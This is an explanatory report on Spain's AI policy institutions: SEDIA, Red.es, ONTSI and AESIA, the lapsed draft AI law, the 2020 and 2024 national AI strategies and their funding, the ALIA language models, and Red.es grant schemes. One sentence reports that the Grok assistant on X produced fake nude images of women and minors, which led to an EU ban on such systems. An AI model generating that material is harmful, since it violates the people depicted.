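# Spain's national AI policy bodies in Madrid: the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence and Red.es

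## The State Secretariat for Digitalisation and AI and the people who have led it

The Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial (SEDIA), part of a central government ministry in Madrid, has directed Spain's national policy on artificial intelligence since January 2020. Its officials draft Spain's AI rules, run the national AI strategy, represent the country abroad on digital questions and award grants. Carme Artigas led it until December 2023, Mayte Ledo led it from January to September 2024, and María González Veracruz has led it since 24 September 2024.

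Each Spanish ministry is led by a minister, who sits in the Council of Ministers, the weekly government meeting that approves decrees, bills, strategies and senior appointments. Under the minister, each State Secretariat covers one policy field and is led by a Secretary of State, a political appointee who is not a member of the Council. State Secretariats contain directorates-general, each led by a director-general, and these contain subdirectorates, where officials do most of the drafting and paperwork. Decrees take effect through publication in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE), the official gazette.

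Some public work happens outside this ladder, in attached bodies. These have their own legal personality but answer to a ministry, usually through one of its State Secretariats. Four names are easy to mix up:

- SEDIA is the State Secretariat that directs national AI policy.
- Red.es is a public business entity, a state body with its own budget, that carries out digital programmes and spends part of the money.
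- ONTSI is the national observatory of technology and society, which publishes figures on digital and AI use in Spain.
- AESIA is the state agency that supervises AI systems.

AESIA has its seat in A Coruña, in the north-west. The other three are in Madrid, where the ministry's address is Calle Mármol 2.

### From the economy ministry to a digital ministry

SEDIA began as part of the economy ministry. On 12 January 2020 the government of Pedro Sánchez reorganised the ministries and created one for Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation. BOE's *Real Decreto 403/2020, de 25 de febrero* (2020) sets out its structure, which included three State Secretariats: one for the economy, one for telecommunications, and SEDIA. The ministry was also responsible for the treasury and public debt management, and the minister chaired the government's committee on economic affairs. Although SEDIA had AI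 in its title, the decree's paragraph on the ministry's remit does not mention AI. It covers telecommunications and digital transformation, and specifically mentions the digitalisation of public administration.

SEDIA also had no directorate for AI at first. Its main unit was the Secretariat-General for Digital Administration, which ran the state's own computing. The government added a Directorate-General for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence in March 2021, inserting it into the decree as article 9 bis. A special commissioner for the "new economy of language", a programme to bring Spanish and the country's other official languages into digital products and AI, remained outside SEDIA and reported directly to the minister.

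In November 2023, at the start of a new term, Sánchez moved digital affairs from the economy ministry to a new ministry, which soon took on responsibility for the civil service too. A decree of 27 February 2024 set out the new ministry's structure and remit, which now included developing and promoting AI. The old decree on the economy ministry ceased to apply on 25 April 2024.

The present structure comes from BOE's *Real Decreto 1185/2024, de 28 de noviembre* (2024), which the Council of Ministers approved two months after González Veracruz took over. The reorganisation broke up the Directorate-General for Digitalisation and AI, so that AI now has a directorate to itself. SEDIA gained responsibility for audiovisual services, on the ground that AI and other technologies were transforming that sector. It lost cybersecurity, along with the oversight of the National Cybersecurity Institute,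 to the State Secretariat for telecommunications. Three directorates-general remain, and their hold on AI is very unequal:

- The Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence implements and monitors the national AI strategy, drafts AI regulation and coordinates its application. It also designs research programmes, promotes the use of AI in business, organises public debate on the technology's risks and monitors the language-economy project that once had its own commissioner.
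- The Directorate-General for Data promotes the sharing and reuse of data among companies, citizens and public bodies, and sets data policy for the central administration. It has no power over AI as such. Its importance to AI policy is that it deals with the raw material.
- The third directorate-general, for digital and audiovisual services, drafts the rules on online platforms, electronic identification and e-commerce, runs digital-skills programmes, and can inspect and fine in the field of digital services. AI comes into its work only indirectly.

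Within the AI directorate, a single subdirectorate is responsible for both getting companies to adopt AI and writing the rules for it. This is not unusual in a ministry, and AESIA handles supervision, but it means the drafting of Spain's AI rules starts in an office that has an interest in wider adoption.

SEDIA sets policy and Red.es is the main body that spends on it, but under the decree SEDIA also awards grants of its own. Its Subdirectorate-General for Aid processes the applications, checks recipients' accounts and recovers money from those who broke the conditions, while each directorate-general signs the award proposals for calls in its own field. A temporary unit monitors investments under the recovery plan, Spain's programme of reforms and spending paid for by the European Union's post-pandemic fund. The Secretary of State, who sets the policy, also chairs Red.es by virtue of the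 office. AESIA also belongs to the ministry through SEDIA.

### Carme Artigas and Mayte Ledo

Artigas, the first Secretary of State, held the post for almost four years, longer than either of her successors so far. The 2020 strategy, the Charter of Digital Rights of 2021 (a non-binding statement of principles) and AESIA's statute of August 2023 all date from her time in office. She is best known for her work in Brussels on the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments negotiate laws, in the second half of 2023, so Artigas led the Council's side in the final talks with the European Parliament. The two sides reached a political agreement in December 2023, and she left office the same month.

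The ministry still claims a good deal of credit for the AI Act, and it is fair to ask how much Spain deserves. The European Commission proposed the regulation in April 2021, and other presidencies negotiated it before Spain's turn came. Spain handled the last round of talks, when they could most easily have failed. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and came into force that August.

Royal Decree 817/2023, of 8 November, created a regulatory sandbox a month before the political agreement on the European AI regulation. A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which AI providers work with the authorities to test whether their systems comply with a set of obligations. Unusually, the Spanish sandbox tested compliance with a regulation that was still a *proposal*, as the decree's title shows. This gave Spain a head start, but the rules that participants were testing against could still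 change.

Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026) describes the sandbox as a satisfactory experience that put Spain ahead of a European obligation. The AI Act did go on to require a national sandbox from every member state, but the judgement that the experience was satisfactory comes from the ministry that organised it.

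In September 2026, Artigas became chair of a new technology committee at Nazca, an investment firm that manages more than €1 billion, and joined its industrial advisory board, according to El Español's *La ex secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e IA Carme Artigas ficha* (2026).

Ledo served for eight months. She arrived in January 2024, when the digital ministry was weeks old and José Luis Escrivá was minister, and left in September, the month Escrivá moved to the Bank of Spain and Óscar López replaced him. Three events during her term shaped SEDIA's later work. The ministry got its detailed structure in February, the Council of Ministers approved the 2024 strategy in May, and the AI Act came into force in August. Her personal role in these events is hard to judge from the outside, and she had little time to carry out the strategy.

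### María González Veracruz and the draft AI law

González Veracruz was Secretary of State for telecommunications in the same ministry before López moved her to SEDIA. The main legislative project of her term has been the organic law for the good use and governance of artificial intelligence. Organic laws need an absolute majority in the Congress of Deputies, the lower house.

Spain needs its own law even though the EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state. The Act requires national governments to name the authorities that will enforce it and to set the penalties. Under Spanish administrative law, only a rule with the rank of a statute can define offences and fines, so a ministerial decree would not be enough.

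The 41-article bill would have given SEDIA new powers (Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026). The Directorate-General for AI was to become a "notifying authority", the office that approves and oversees the organisations that certify AI systems before they go on sale. Its role would have covered the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes systems for hiring and education, and the national accreditation body was to help with the technical evaluation. SEDIA would also have had the right to propose new supervisors to the Council of Ministers whenever the EU added to its lists of banned or high-risk systems.

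Other bodies were to supervise the market and fine offenders. AESIA was the default supervisor, but the data protection agency was to oversee AI used in border control and biometric identification, and the General Council of the Judiciary was to oversee AI used in the courts. Existing authorities would continue to supervise products they already regulated, such as toys, machinery and medical devices. The same applied to finance, where slides from La Moncloa (2026), the prime minister's office, list the Bank of Spain, the securities regulator and the insurance directorate. The bill did not cover general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots, because EU law reserves their supervision for the European Commission.

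Fines ran up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for the most serious offences, and up to €500,000 or 0.5% for minor ones. Offenders could reduce their fines by paying early or fixing the problem, and the authorities had to consider a company's size.

Two further parts of the bill concerned the state itself. The first set rules for sandboxes. AESIA would run the national one, and other supervisors could open their own within their sectors, provided the authorities responsible for fundamental rights took part. The second would have required central government to keep an inventory of the AI systems it uses in administrative procedures, including those that are not high-risk, and to appoint "AI delegates" to coordinate compliance and advise on purchases. These requirements had no basis in the AI Act and came, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, from numerous proposals in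 the public consultation. Later decrees were to fill in the details of both parts. The inventory may have been the most useful part of the bill for citizens, who currently struggle to find out where the administration uses AI in handling their cases.

ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported in June that the bill also worried the country's highest data-protection authority, with the warning that "society must be vigilant".

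The AI bill never became law. The Council of Ministers approved a first draft in March 2025, and the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2025) announced that the preparatory steps would follow the urgent procedure. The Council did not send the finished bill to Congress until 26 May 2026. On 8 June the governing board of the Congress sent it to the committee on economy, trade and digital transformation, with 30 June as the deadline for amendments. On 5 October, Sánchez called an early general election for 29 November. *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario* (Caballero, 2026), a report for the public broadcaster RTVE, lists the regulation of AI among the measures that Congress would now not pass.

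A few proposals do survive a dissolution. El Plural's *La herencia recibida del 29-N* (2026) counted fourteen: two reforms of regional statutes, five initiatives from the regions and seven from citizens. A government bill fits none of these groups, so a new government that wants the law will have to approve it again and send it to the new Congress. Meanwhile, the AI Act's bans and duties still apply in Spain, as across the EU, but the Spanish law that was to set fines for breaching them has not been passed. The bill lapsed because of the early election, but the timetable suggests that the government also played a large part, since the text spent about fourteen months with the executive and four in Congress.

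The department had more success in Brussels and with Latin America. On 7 May 2026 the EU agreed to add two kinds of system that generate sexual deepfakes to the eight kinds of system the AI Act already banned. Spain proposed the change, with French support, after the scandal over Grok, the assistant on the social network X, which had produced fake nude images of women and minors. An Ibero-American AI alliance was approved in Madrid in November 2026. The 2024 decree makes SEDIA responsible, in collaboration with the foreign ministry, for Spain's international relations on digital policy, with "special focus" on the Ibero-American region. The alliance is only weeks old, which is too new to judge.

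### The department's case and its critics

López and González Veracruz have argued publicly that regulation and growth go together. Presenting the bill in May 2026, López called Spain the best example that regulation and innovation do not compete, and claimed world leadership for the country in developing, adopting and regulating AI. As evidence he cited two EU-backed "AI factories", the company Multiverse Computing, the state's Spanish-language model ALIA, and studies by Stanford University and Microsoft. In September, El Plural's *Óscar López pone límites a la IA pero pide no tenerle miedo* (2026) reported his view that Spain is "very well positioned" on regulation and should control AI's risks without giving up its potential.

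González Veracruz has put more weight on rights and work. At an industry summit in June 2026, she argued that AI should widen rights, strengthen competitiveness and make the digital transformation more human (Muñoz-Gallego, 2026, *González Veracruz impulsa la IA como clave para derechos y competitividad*). By October she was calling AI's effect on employment one of the great challenges of the labour market and a priority to regulate (Murcia.com, 2026, *María González Veracruz*). The bill was more cautious about employment. According to its preamble, AI replaces some tasks, complements others and creates new occupations, and the net effect depends on which of the three prevails. None of the bill's main provisions dealt directly with jobs.

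The sharpest criticism has come from the technology industry. On 1 September 2026, El Español's *A Óscar López le "sobra ambición digital"* (2026) described an industry pleading with the ministry to listen to it. The article's more specific complaints were that the government was backing away from Sánchez's promise to bring a chip factory to Spain and would not clarify exactly how it was using European funds. Speaking in Santander, López defended the government's push on AI and treated it as settled that Spain would get a "gigafactory", a very large computing centre for AI. That is a different project from the chip factory, and his reply did not explain how the funds were being used.

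In the last week of the election campaign, Jesús Herrero, the director-general of Red.es, set out the digital record and programme of the governing Socialist party, the PSOE. He praised Spain's position in connectivity and digital public services but warned of shortcomings in AI and in skills, according to El Español's *Jesús Herrero (PSOE) reivindica el avance digital de España ante una legislatura* (2026). The warning deserves some weight because a party spokesman has good reason to make the record look good during a campaign. It is hard to reconcile with López's claim, six months earlier, that Spain leads the world in developing and adopting AI.

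### Who is in charge after the election

On 14 September 2026, López told an audience in Madrid that he would stay on as minister while standing as a candidate there, for as long as Sánchez saw fit (Europa Press, *Óscar López dice que compatibilizará el Ministerio con la candidatura a Madrid*, 2026). Under the Spanish constitution, a government's term ends with a general election, and its ministers stay on as caretakers until a new government takes office. López is therefore now the caretaker minister, unless Sánchez replaced him during the autumn.

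González Veracruz has probably stayed on as well, though this is an inference. An election does not by itself remove a Secretary of State, who leaves when the Council of Ministers dismisses her.

The future of the ministry above her is less certain. The next government has to decide whether to keep a digital ministry, which only six of Europe's sixteen most influential countries have, according to El Español's *La élite europea en política digital* (2026). SEDIA could exist without one, as it did for its first four years, when it was part of the economy ministry.

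## The national AI strategies of 2020 and 2024

SEDIA has coordinated two national AI strategies. Pedro Sánchez presented the first on 2 December 2020, when Artigas was Secretary of State, with €600 million of public money for 2021 to 2023. The Council of Ministers approved the second on 14 May 2024, when Ledo held that post, and the ministry announced another €1.5 billion for 2024 and 2025. Much of this money came from programmes that were not mainly about AI. The next government will inherit the second strategy, whose last deadline passed in mid-2026.

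### The 2020 strategy and Component 16

The science ministry had published a research strategy for AI in March 2019. The Government of Spain's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2020) built on it and added business, public services and rights. Its seven aims were scientific excellence, world leadership in AI tools for the Spanish language, skilled jobs, higher productivity, public trust, a global debate on humanist values, and an inclusive and sustainable AI. SEDIA divided the work into six axes and thirty measures, as a framework for 2020 to 2025:

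- Research (seven measures), including a network of excellence, research contracts and "missions" on large social problems.
- Skills (four), including a national digital skills plan and a programme to attract foreign talent.
- Data and infrastructure (five), including a data office, language technology and supercomputing.
- Firms (four), including grants for adopting AI and Next Tech, a public-private venture capital fund.
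- Public administration (five), including an innovation laboratory called GobTechLab.
- Ethics and regulation (five), including a quality seal, the Charter of Digital Rights and observatories to assess the social effects of algorithms.

The summary list gives no budget or deadline for any of the thirty measures, which makes it hard to judge later whether the government carried them out. The government defended this by arguing that AI changes too fast for a fixed plan. It called the strategy a "living and flexible" document and promised a new version within two years, but took almost three and a half to produce one. The new version was to draw on comments from the public and the conclusions of an expert advisory council.

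La Moncloa's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020), the official note on Sánchez's presentation, gives the same €600 million figure as the strategy. Next Tech was in addition to that amount, and the government thought the package could attract about €3.3 billion in private investment.

The AI strategy became component 16 of the recovery plan. According to the Government of Spain's *Componente 16*, the component had €500 million, all from the EU fund: €299.6 million for 2021, €113.8 million for 2022 and €86.6 million for 2023. The other €100 million of the headline figure falls outside the component. Another government description assigns the whole €500 million to a single reform, the strategy itself. The government planned to start fast, with €330 million for AI and the data economy in the 2021 state budget alone, according to ESmartCity (2020).

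### Where the first €600 million went

The *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, gives the best account of the spending, breaking down the €600 million as it stood in April 2024.

| Programme | € million | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| RETECH and cybersecurity procurement | 317 | Digital projects with the regions; purchases by the National Cybersecurity Institute |
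| AI in value chains | 105 | 217 projects in firms |
| R&D missions | 50 | Five joint research projects |
| Interdisciplinary networks | 32 | Research groups from several fields |
| University chairs | 25.8 | 23 chairs |
| Language technologies | 23.85 | Seven projects in Spanish and the co-official languages |
| Quantum Spain | 22 | A quantum computer and its infrastructure |
| Spain Talent Hub | 18 | Training and keeping researchers |
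| Ethics and regulation | 3.3 | Guides to the AI Act, the design of AESIA, the Charter of Digital Rights |
| Green algorithms | 3.24 | Energy-efficient AI |

The total matches the 2020 promise almost exactly, but more than half of it is in the top row, and neither RETECH nor the cybersecurity purchases were among the thirty measures of 2020. Without that row, the ministry had put about €283 million into the strategy's programmes, less than half of what it had announced. RETECH did have some connection to the strategy, since territorial cohesion was one of the strategy's goals and SEDIA had promised to involve the regions. Still, the match between €600 million promised and €600 million "mobilised" is weaker evidence of delivery than it looks.

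The ethics axis, one of six, contained five of the thirty measures but received about half of one percent of the money. This need not mean neglect, since guides and a charter cost little to write, but the observatories that were to study the effects of algorithms would have cost more.

### The 2024 strategy and its €1.5 billion

The 2024 strategy has three axes and eight "levers". The first axis covers the means of building AI (supercomputing, data centres, language models and skilled people), and the second covers its use in public administration and firms, together with cybersecurity. The third consists entirely of AESIA's work. Unlike in 2020, the ministry published a table of milestones with dates, and with amounts and funding sources for most of the large items:

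| Project | € million | Source | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI cluster for the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer | 55–90 | Recovery plan, Component 16 | End of 2025 |
| National supercomputing network | 5 | Component 16 | End of 2024 |
| ALIA language models | 10.1 | Component 16 | Summer 2024 to end of 2025 |
| Continuing existing projects; specialised models for firms | 300 | EU regional development fund | End of 2025 |
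| Scholarships and AI training | 150 | Component 19 | End of 2025 |
| "Excellent AI" research call | 10 | Component 16 | End of 2025 |
| Public-sector AI laboratory | 21 | Component 13 | End of 2024 |
| Software and advice for small firms | Up to 650 | Component 13 | End of 2024 |
| Investment in AI companies | 400 | Next Tech | Mid-2026 |

These amounts total between €1,601 million and €1,636 million, slightly more than the headline €1.5 billion. The ministry presents the €1.5 billion as additional to the €600 million already mobilised in its press release, *The Government approves the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024).

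The 2024 strategy's funding was additional to earlier AI spending, but little of it looks like money raised specifically for AI. The €400 million from Next Tech is a tenth of what that fund might invest in total, and the fund was already in the 2020 strategy. The €350 million for software came through an expansion of Kit Digital, an existing subsidy for small firms. A scholarship programme worth €120 million had opened in April 2024, a month before the Council of Ministers approved the strategy. Component 16, the part of the recovery plan reserved for AI, supplied between €80 million and €115 million, or at most 7% of the total. The strategy contains no figure for money that the state would not otherwise have spent, so the amount of new money cannot be calculated precisely. It is probably fairest to say that the government directed existing European and state funds towards AI.

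About two-thirds of the package was for firms, through the subsidies and Next Tech. The advice programme, Kit Consulting, had up to €300 million for a potential 15,000 firms, or about €20,000 each.

The computing money went to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), whose MareNostrum 5 supercomputer cost €151 million and could do about 312 petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). The new cluster was to raise this above 450 petaflops. The ministry wanted to open 20% of the machine to industry, after two decades in which Spanish supercomputing had mainly served researchers. It also wanted to back the BSC's bid to host one of the EU's first "AI factories".

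The ministry designed a process for adopting AI in public administration. A public body proposes a use for AI, and the Secretariat-General for Digital Administration ranks the proposals. Small firms and start-ups then build the chosen tools, mostly by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on specialised text. AESIA checks the results, and the working tools go into a shared catalogue for other bodies to reuse.

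One example was a voice assistant for 060, the government's information line, that would recognise the caller's age and mood. This was an odd project to showcase in a strategy that emphasises trust so heavily. However, the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition would not have applied to it, because the ban covers only workplaces and schools.

### What changed between the two

Most of the 2020 programme survived in some form. Supercomputing, research talent, Spanish-language technology, energy-efficient AI, grants for small firms and Next Tech all appear in both strategies. The public-sector laboratory also appears in both, though in 2024 the ministry listed it both as a project under way and as something to create by the end of the year. The Directorate-General for Data succeeded the 2020 data office and is more powerful.

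The items dropped between the 2020 and 2024 strategies were mostly social. In 2020 SEDIA named four cross-cutting challenges: the gender gap in AI jobs, the green transition, territorial cohesion and the digital divide. Only the green transition has its own milestones in the 2024 table. The table also leaves out the 2020 strategy's observatories on public-sector algorithms and Data for Social Good, a project to use public and citizen-generated data for collective benefit.

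Most of the additions in the 2024 strategy stem from generative AI. In 2020, language technology meant translation, chatbots and text processing. By 2024 the ministry wanted a foundation model, a large general-purpose system on which others can build applications, and the computing power and data centres to go with it. Cybersecurity became a separate lever, which included a promise of a cybersecurity law by the end of 2024.

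The approach to safety and rights also changed. The 2020 strategy's ethics axis dealt with bias, discrimination, privacy and whether people could trace and explain decisions. It relied on soft instruments such as the seal, the charter and public forums, plus a catalogue of checks on algorithms beyond European certification. None of the thirty measures set up an authority that could issue fines.

In 2024 the ministry assigned nearly everything to AESIA: supervision of high-risk systems, the regulatory sandbox, the national debate on AI's limits and Spain's seat on the European AI committee. It also asked the agency to follow "frontier" AI, meaning present and future systems that could be extremely powerful or socially harmful, and to work with the British and American AI safety institutes. The 2020 strategy had no equivalent task.

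This is a broader view of what can go wrong, and supervision by an agency with legal powers is worth more than a seal. But the milestones table lists no funding for AESIA and only one target, that it be operational by the end of 2024. The agency has its own budget outside the strategy, so nobody can use the strategy to check whether the funds were enough for such a long list of duties.

### ALIA: policy in Madrid, computing in Barcelona

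ALIA is a family of open language models in Spanish and the co-official languages, which the strategy lists as Catalan, Basque, Galician and Valencian. Spanish usually makes up less than 5% of the text used to train large models. The ministry justified ALIA by arguing that this low share causes errors and bias and makes models miss cultural nuance. Spanish and the co-official languages together were to make up more than 20% of ALIA's training text.

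Fourteen institutions were to sign the agreement that governs the project. SEDIA leads it and sets its aims. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) coordinates the technical work, assembles the text and trains the models. The Royal Spanish Academy and its counterparts for the other languages oversee linguistic correctness, and the National Library contributes its collections. The science ministry chairs the BSC's governing body, so SEDIA depends on a machine and a team outside its authority.

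AESIA is responsible for validating the models and vouching for their transparency. This design is weak because AESIA answers to the ministry through SEDIA itself, and an outside evaluator would be more convincing.

The 2024 timetable was detailed:

1. A first model in the summer of 2024, and a family of multilingual base models, which only continue a text, in the third quarter.
2. Versions trained to follow instructions in the fourth quarter, with specialised models for fields such as medicine and law by the end of the year.
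3. "Iberian" models, restricted to Spanish, Portuguese and the co-official languages, and a second multilingual generation during 2025.

The planned models ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), with models of up to 170 billion to follow once MareNostrum 5 had its new cluster.

The ministry set aside €3.4 million for text, €2.2 million for the foundation models, €3 million for specialised models and €1.5 million for evaluation. The total of €10.1 million, which El Periódico de Ceuta also gives as the initial investment, is well under 1% of the strategy's total. The real cost is higher because this excludes the supercomputer, which is a separate item.

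Sánchez presented ALIA in Madrid on 20 January 2025. ESmartCity (2025) reported that the government announced that day that the first models were available to everyone. A first model had been promised for summer 2024, so the release was about four months late, a short delay for a project of this kind.

The targets are harder to judge. In the body of the strategy, the ministry aims for a collection of 4 trillion words, but the minimum in the milestones table, the official list of results to be achieved, is 4 billion. The lower number must be a mistake, because the ministry said it already had 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 36 European languages. The ministry also set no target for how many firms or public bodies should use ALIA, although it was built for them to use.

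### The R&D missions

The missions are useful to compare because they began in 2020 and had time to run. Measure 7 of the 2020 strategy called for a programme of AI research missions for "great social challenges". By April 2024, the ministry had reported €50 million for five projects in areas such as health, agriculture and energy. SEDIA coordinated the strategy, and 78 organisations shared the research.

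The government kept its promise, which was only to create a programme. The ministry's account covers the programme's money, partners and subjects, but not what the projects discovered or whether a hospital, farm or power company now uses the results.

### Evidence on delivery

The rest of the record has the same problem. The spending figures above come from the government that spent the money, and they mostly cover inputs. Even the number of measures changed, from thirty in the 2020 strategy to twenty, grouped in six axes, in a report by the Government of Spain (2023).

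The 2024 milestones are better, but many describe activities rather than results. For small firms, the milestone is "programmes to promote adoption" by the end of 2024. The strategy gives a starting point, with 11.8% of firms with ten or more employees using AI, but no target percentage, which would have been easy to write and check.

At least one round of AI research funding has slipped by a year. Casadomo (2025) reported in April 2025 that the Council of Ministers had authorised the State Research Agency to award €31 million, extendable to €36 million, for AI projects of up to €2 million each. This call replaced one that the authorities had cancelled in 2024. It belongs to the state research plan for 2024 to 2027 and seems to be separate from the strategy's own €10 million call.

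For the first €600 million, the government has a reasonable answer to the technology industry's complaint about European funds, because it published breakdowns by programme and sector. But those breakdowns stop in April 2024 and do not separate grants awarded from money paid out. The strategy gives only planned amounts for the €1.5 billion.

An advisory council was to assess each strategy. The council for the 2020 strategy was to monitor and evaluate it independently, using criteria fixed in advance. A month after the 2024 strategy, an order in the BOE (2024) made an International Advisory Council on AI responsible for assessing it and proposing changes for later versions. The ministry also committed to an annual progress report, but the report goes to the Council of Ministers, which is part of the government, and the strategy does not require its publication.

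In 2020 SEDIA said that GobTechLab would set up a register of the automated systems in use across the public administration, with an ethical and legal assessment of them. The register is not among the 2024 milestones. It reappeared as the inventory in the draft AI law, but that bill lapsed.

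## What Red.es and the observatory ONTSI do

Red.es runs digital programmes for the Spanish government. It awards AI grants to firms, manages the Kit Digital voucher scheme for small businesses, and keeps the registry of .es internet addresses. It also houses the observatory ONTSI.

### What a public business entity is

Red.es began as Red Técnica Española de Televisión, which had the exclusive right to carry television signals around Spain until April 2000. As that monopoly ended, the government gave the entity new work, including the .es registry in March 2000, and a law of December 2000 renamed it Red.es. Its current legal basis is an additional provision of the 2014 telecommunications law and the statute in BOE's *Real Decreto 164/2002, de 8 de febrero* (2002).

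As a public business entity, Red.es has its own legal personality, so it can own property and sign contracts in its own name. Private law governs most of what it does, but administrative law applies when it uses public powers, for example to award a grant. It draws up its own budget, with income from the state, services and .es domain fees. Most of its staff have ordinary employment contracts.

The table compares it with a directorate-general and with the data protection agency, which is an independent authority.

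| | Directorate-general | Red.es | Data protection agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | None of its own | Its own | Its own |
| Money | Part of the ministry's budget | Own budget and assets | Own budget |
| Who appoints the head | Council of Ministers | The board, on its president's proposal | Council of Ministers, after a vote in Congress, for a fixed term |
| Who can give it instructions | The ministry | The State Secretariat and other state bodies that commission work | Nobody in the government |

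The board of Red.es has a president, the director-general, a secretary and 10 to 15 other members. The minister chooses those other members from central administration staff, normally at the rank of subdirector-general or above. González Veracruz is the president, as Secretary of State. The statute still names older ministries, but its last article passes their functions to whichever office takes over their powers.

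Red.es has less freedom than this legal form suggests. The statute makes it an in-house provider (*medio propio*) for the central government, so it must carry out the work that state bodies assign to it within its field. The commissioning body sets the instructions unilaterally and pays a tariff fixed by the Secretary of State. The statute describes the relationship as "internal, dependent and subordinate". Ministries can use Red.es without putting the work out to tender, but Red.es must follow procurement law when it hires contractors.

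Red.es has its headquarters in the Edificio Bronce on Plaza Manuel Gómez Moreno in Madrid, according to a procurement notice in BOE (2026). Its board appointed the director-general, Jesús Herrero, on 28 November 2023 (Red.es' *Modificación de las bases de la convocatoria de personal de alta dirección*, 2026). He had previously been chief of staff at the State Secretariat and a member of the Red.es board, and he took part in the working groups that designed Kit Digital, according to Red.es.

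Herrero's career shows how close the two bodies are. His post has no fixed term, and the board can dismiss him if the Secretary of State proposes it. It would be hard to imagine the head of an independent regulator having a role like his in the Socialist campaign in November 2026. It is less surprising at Red.es because it carries out government policy, although it also has to choose fairly between competing firms.

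### How an AI policy becomes a payment

The RedIA call of 2025, for research and development in firms, is a good example because it has run from the announcement to the awards:

1. SEDIA sets the aim. The 2020 strategy promised grants for firms that develop AI (measure 6) and for firms that build it into their production (measure 17). In the text of the call, Red.es (2025) gives both measures as its basis.
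2. The ministry publishes the rules in the BOE. These cover who can apply, which projects qualify and how Red.es pays. RedIA used an order of December 2019, amended in 2021, so its basic rules are slightly older than SEDIA itself.
3. Red.es opens the call. Herrero signed it on 22 July 2025, and the BOE published a summary a week later. Firms had until noon on 30 September to apply.
4. Red.es scores the applications. The consultancy Intelectium lists 30 points for strategy and market, 30 for technology, 20 for the team, 10 for the firm's finances, and 10 for social impact and gender equality. Projects needed at least 15 points for strategy and 5 for finances.
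5. Red.es pays 40% of the grant in advance. The firm must first provide a guarantee for the whole advance, and the payment does not mean that Red.es has approved any work.
6. Recipients account for what they spent. Under Spain's general subsidy law, they must return money that they cannot justify. The state's own auditors check Red.es under the general budget law.

Under the statute, firms appeal the director-general's administrative decisions to the president of Red.es, who is the Secretary of State. The person who set the policy therefore also reviews complaints about how Red.es applied it, before any case reaches a court.

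RedIA had €130 million from the EU's regional development fund, divided among the regions. Only companies could apply, not public enterprises, non-profit bodies or consortia. Each project needed a budget of between €400,000 and €5 million (BOE's *Extracto de la Resolución de 22 de julio de 2025*, 2025).

More than a thousand projects applied and 300 won. Óscar López announced the results in his Santander speech on 31 August 2026. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno reparte 180 millones para acelerar la implantación* (2026), small and medium-sized firms had 70% of the winning projects, which include digital assistants, robotics and computer vision.

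The average is about €433,000 per project. López said the grants ranged from €400,000 to €5 million, but he probably confused them with project budgets, since in the call those limits apply to budgets. If every grant had been at least €400,000, the 300 winners would have used up €120 million, leaving enough for only two grants of €5 million.

Smaller firms won 70% of the projects, but according to Red.es they make up 99.9% of Spanish companies, so the remaining 0.1% won about 30%. This is unsurprising, since the smallest eligible project costs €400,000. A firm with an average grant would also need a guarantee of roughly €173,000 to receive its advance, which is an obstacle for a small company.

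The process was slow for this technology. Firms submitted their project plans by September 2025 and learned the funding decisions eleven months later. They could start work as soon as they applied, but those that waited for the money began with plans almost a year old. Firms have up to 15 months from the award to finish, so the last project results should arrive around the end of 2027.

A separate call, RedIA Salud, gave €50 million to 72 health projects, an average of about €694,000 each. The ministry wrote new rules for the call and opened it in a single order (BOE's *Orden TDF/1213/2025, de 14 de octubre*, 2025).

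RedIA is the successor to a September 2021 call that offered €105 million and gave firms about a month to apply, according to esmartcity.es (2021). The amount matches the "AI in value chains" line in the ministry's accounts. The 2021 call covered AI and "other digital technologies", which the 2025 call changed to "other dual technologies", meaning those with both civil and military uses. Red.es justified the new wording by citing European Commission documents on security and defence.

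### Paying others to build shared tools

Red.es can also sign agreements with partners instead of awarding grants to individual firms. In March 2026, González Veracruz announced €40 million for AI tools that start-ups and small firms could adapt to their own work (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *The Government will invest 40 million euros to facilitate the access*, 2026). Red.es opened the scheme on 9 September and gave applicants two months to apply.

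Business associations and technology centres could apply, alone or in groups of up to five. Each agreement lasts two years and must produce at least 30 uses of AI for real business problems, at least 15 of them general enough for other firms to reuse. Red.es pays up to 80% of each project from its own funds, with a limit of €12 million, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno movilizará 40 millones de euros para impulsar el desarrollo* (2026).

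If the winners ask for the maximum, the budget will cover only about three agreements, and the guaranteed output would be around 45 reusable tools. Whether this is good value depends on how many firms use the tools, and the announced terms set no minimum number. One advantage over RedIA is that a firm could benefit without having €400,000 to spend on its own project.

### Kit Digital and the AI voucher

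When Sánchez announced Kit Digital in 2021, it had €3 billion from the recovery plan and was meant to reach one million small firms and self-employed people, according to The Nomad Today. That budget was about 23 times RedIA's, but it would average only €3,000 per recipient. The first call offered €500 million to firms with 10 to 49 employees.

Recipients use the voucher to buy digital services from approved suppliers. Most of the services in the original catalogue were ordinary ones, such as websites, online shops and electronic invoicing. Kit Digital's spending should therefore not count as AI spending, even though the 2024 strategy expanded the scheme to pay for AI software.

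A scheme with a million small payments is hard to police. Inspecting every €3,000 purchase would cost a noticeable part of the grant, and a supplier can profit by selling the same package to hundreds of firms whether or not they need it. Because the money came from the recovery plan, EU anti-fraud requirements apply, and Red.es (2025) lists them among the rules it must follow. The number of vouchers paid is a poor measure of success, since a website that nobody updates counts as much as one that brings in customers.

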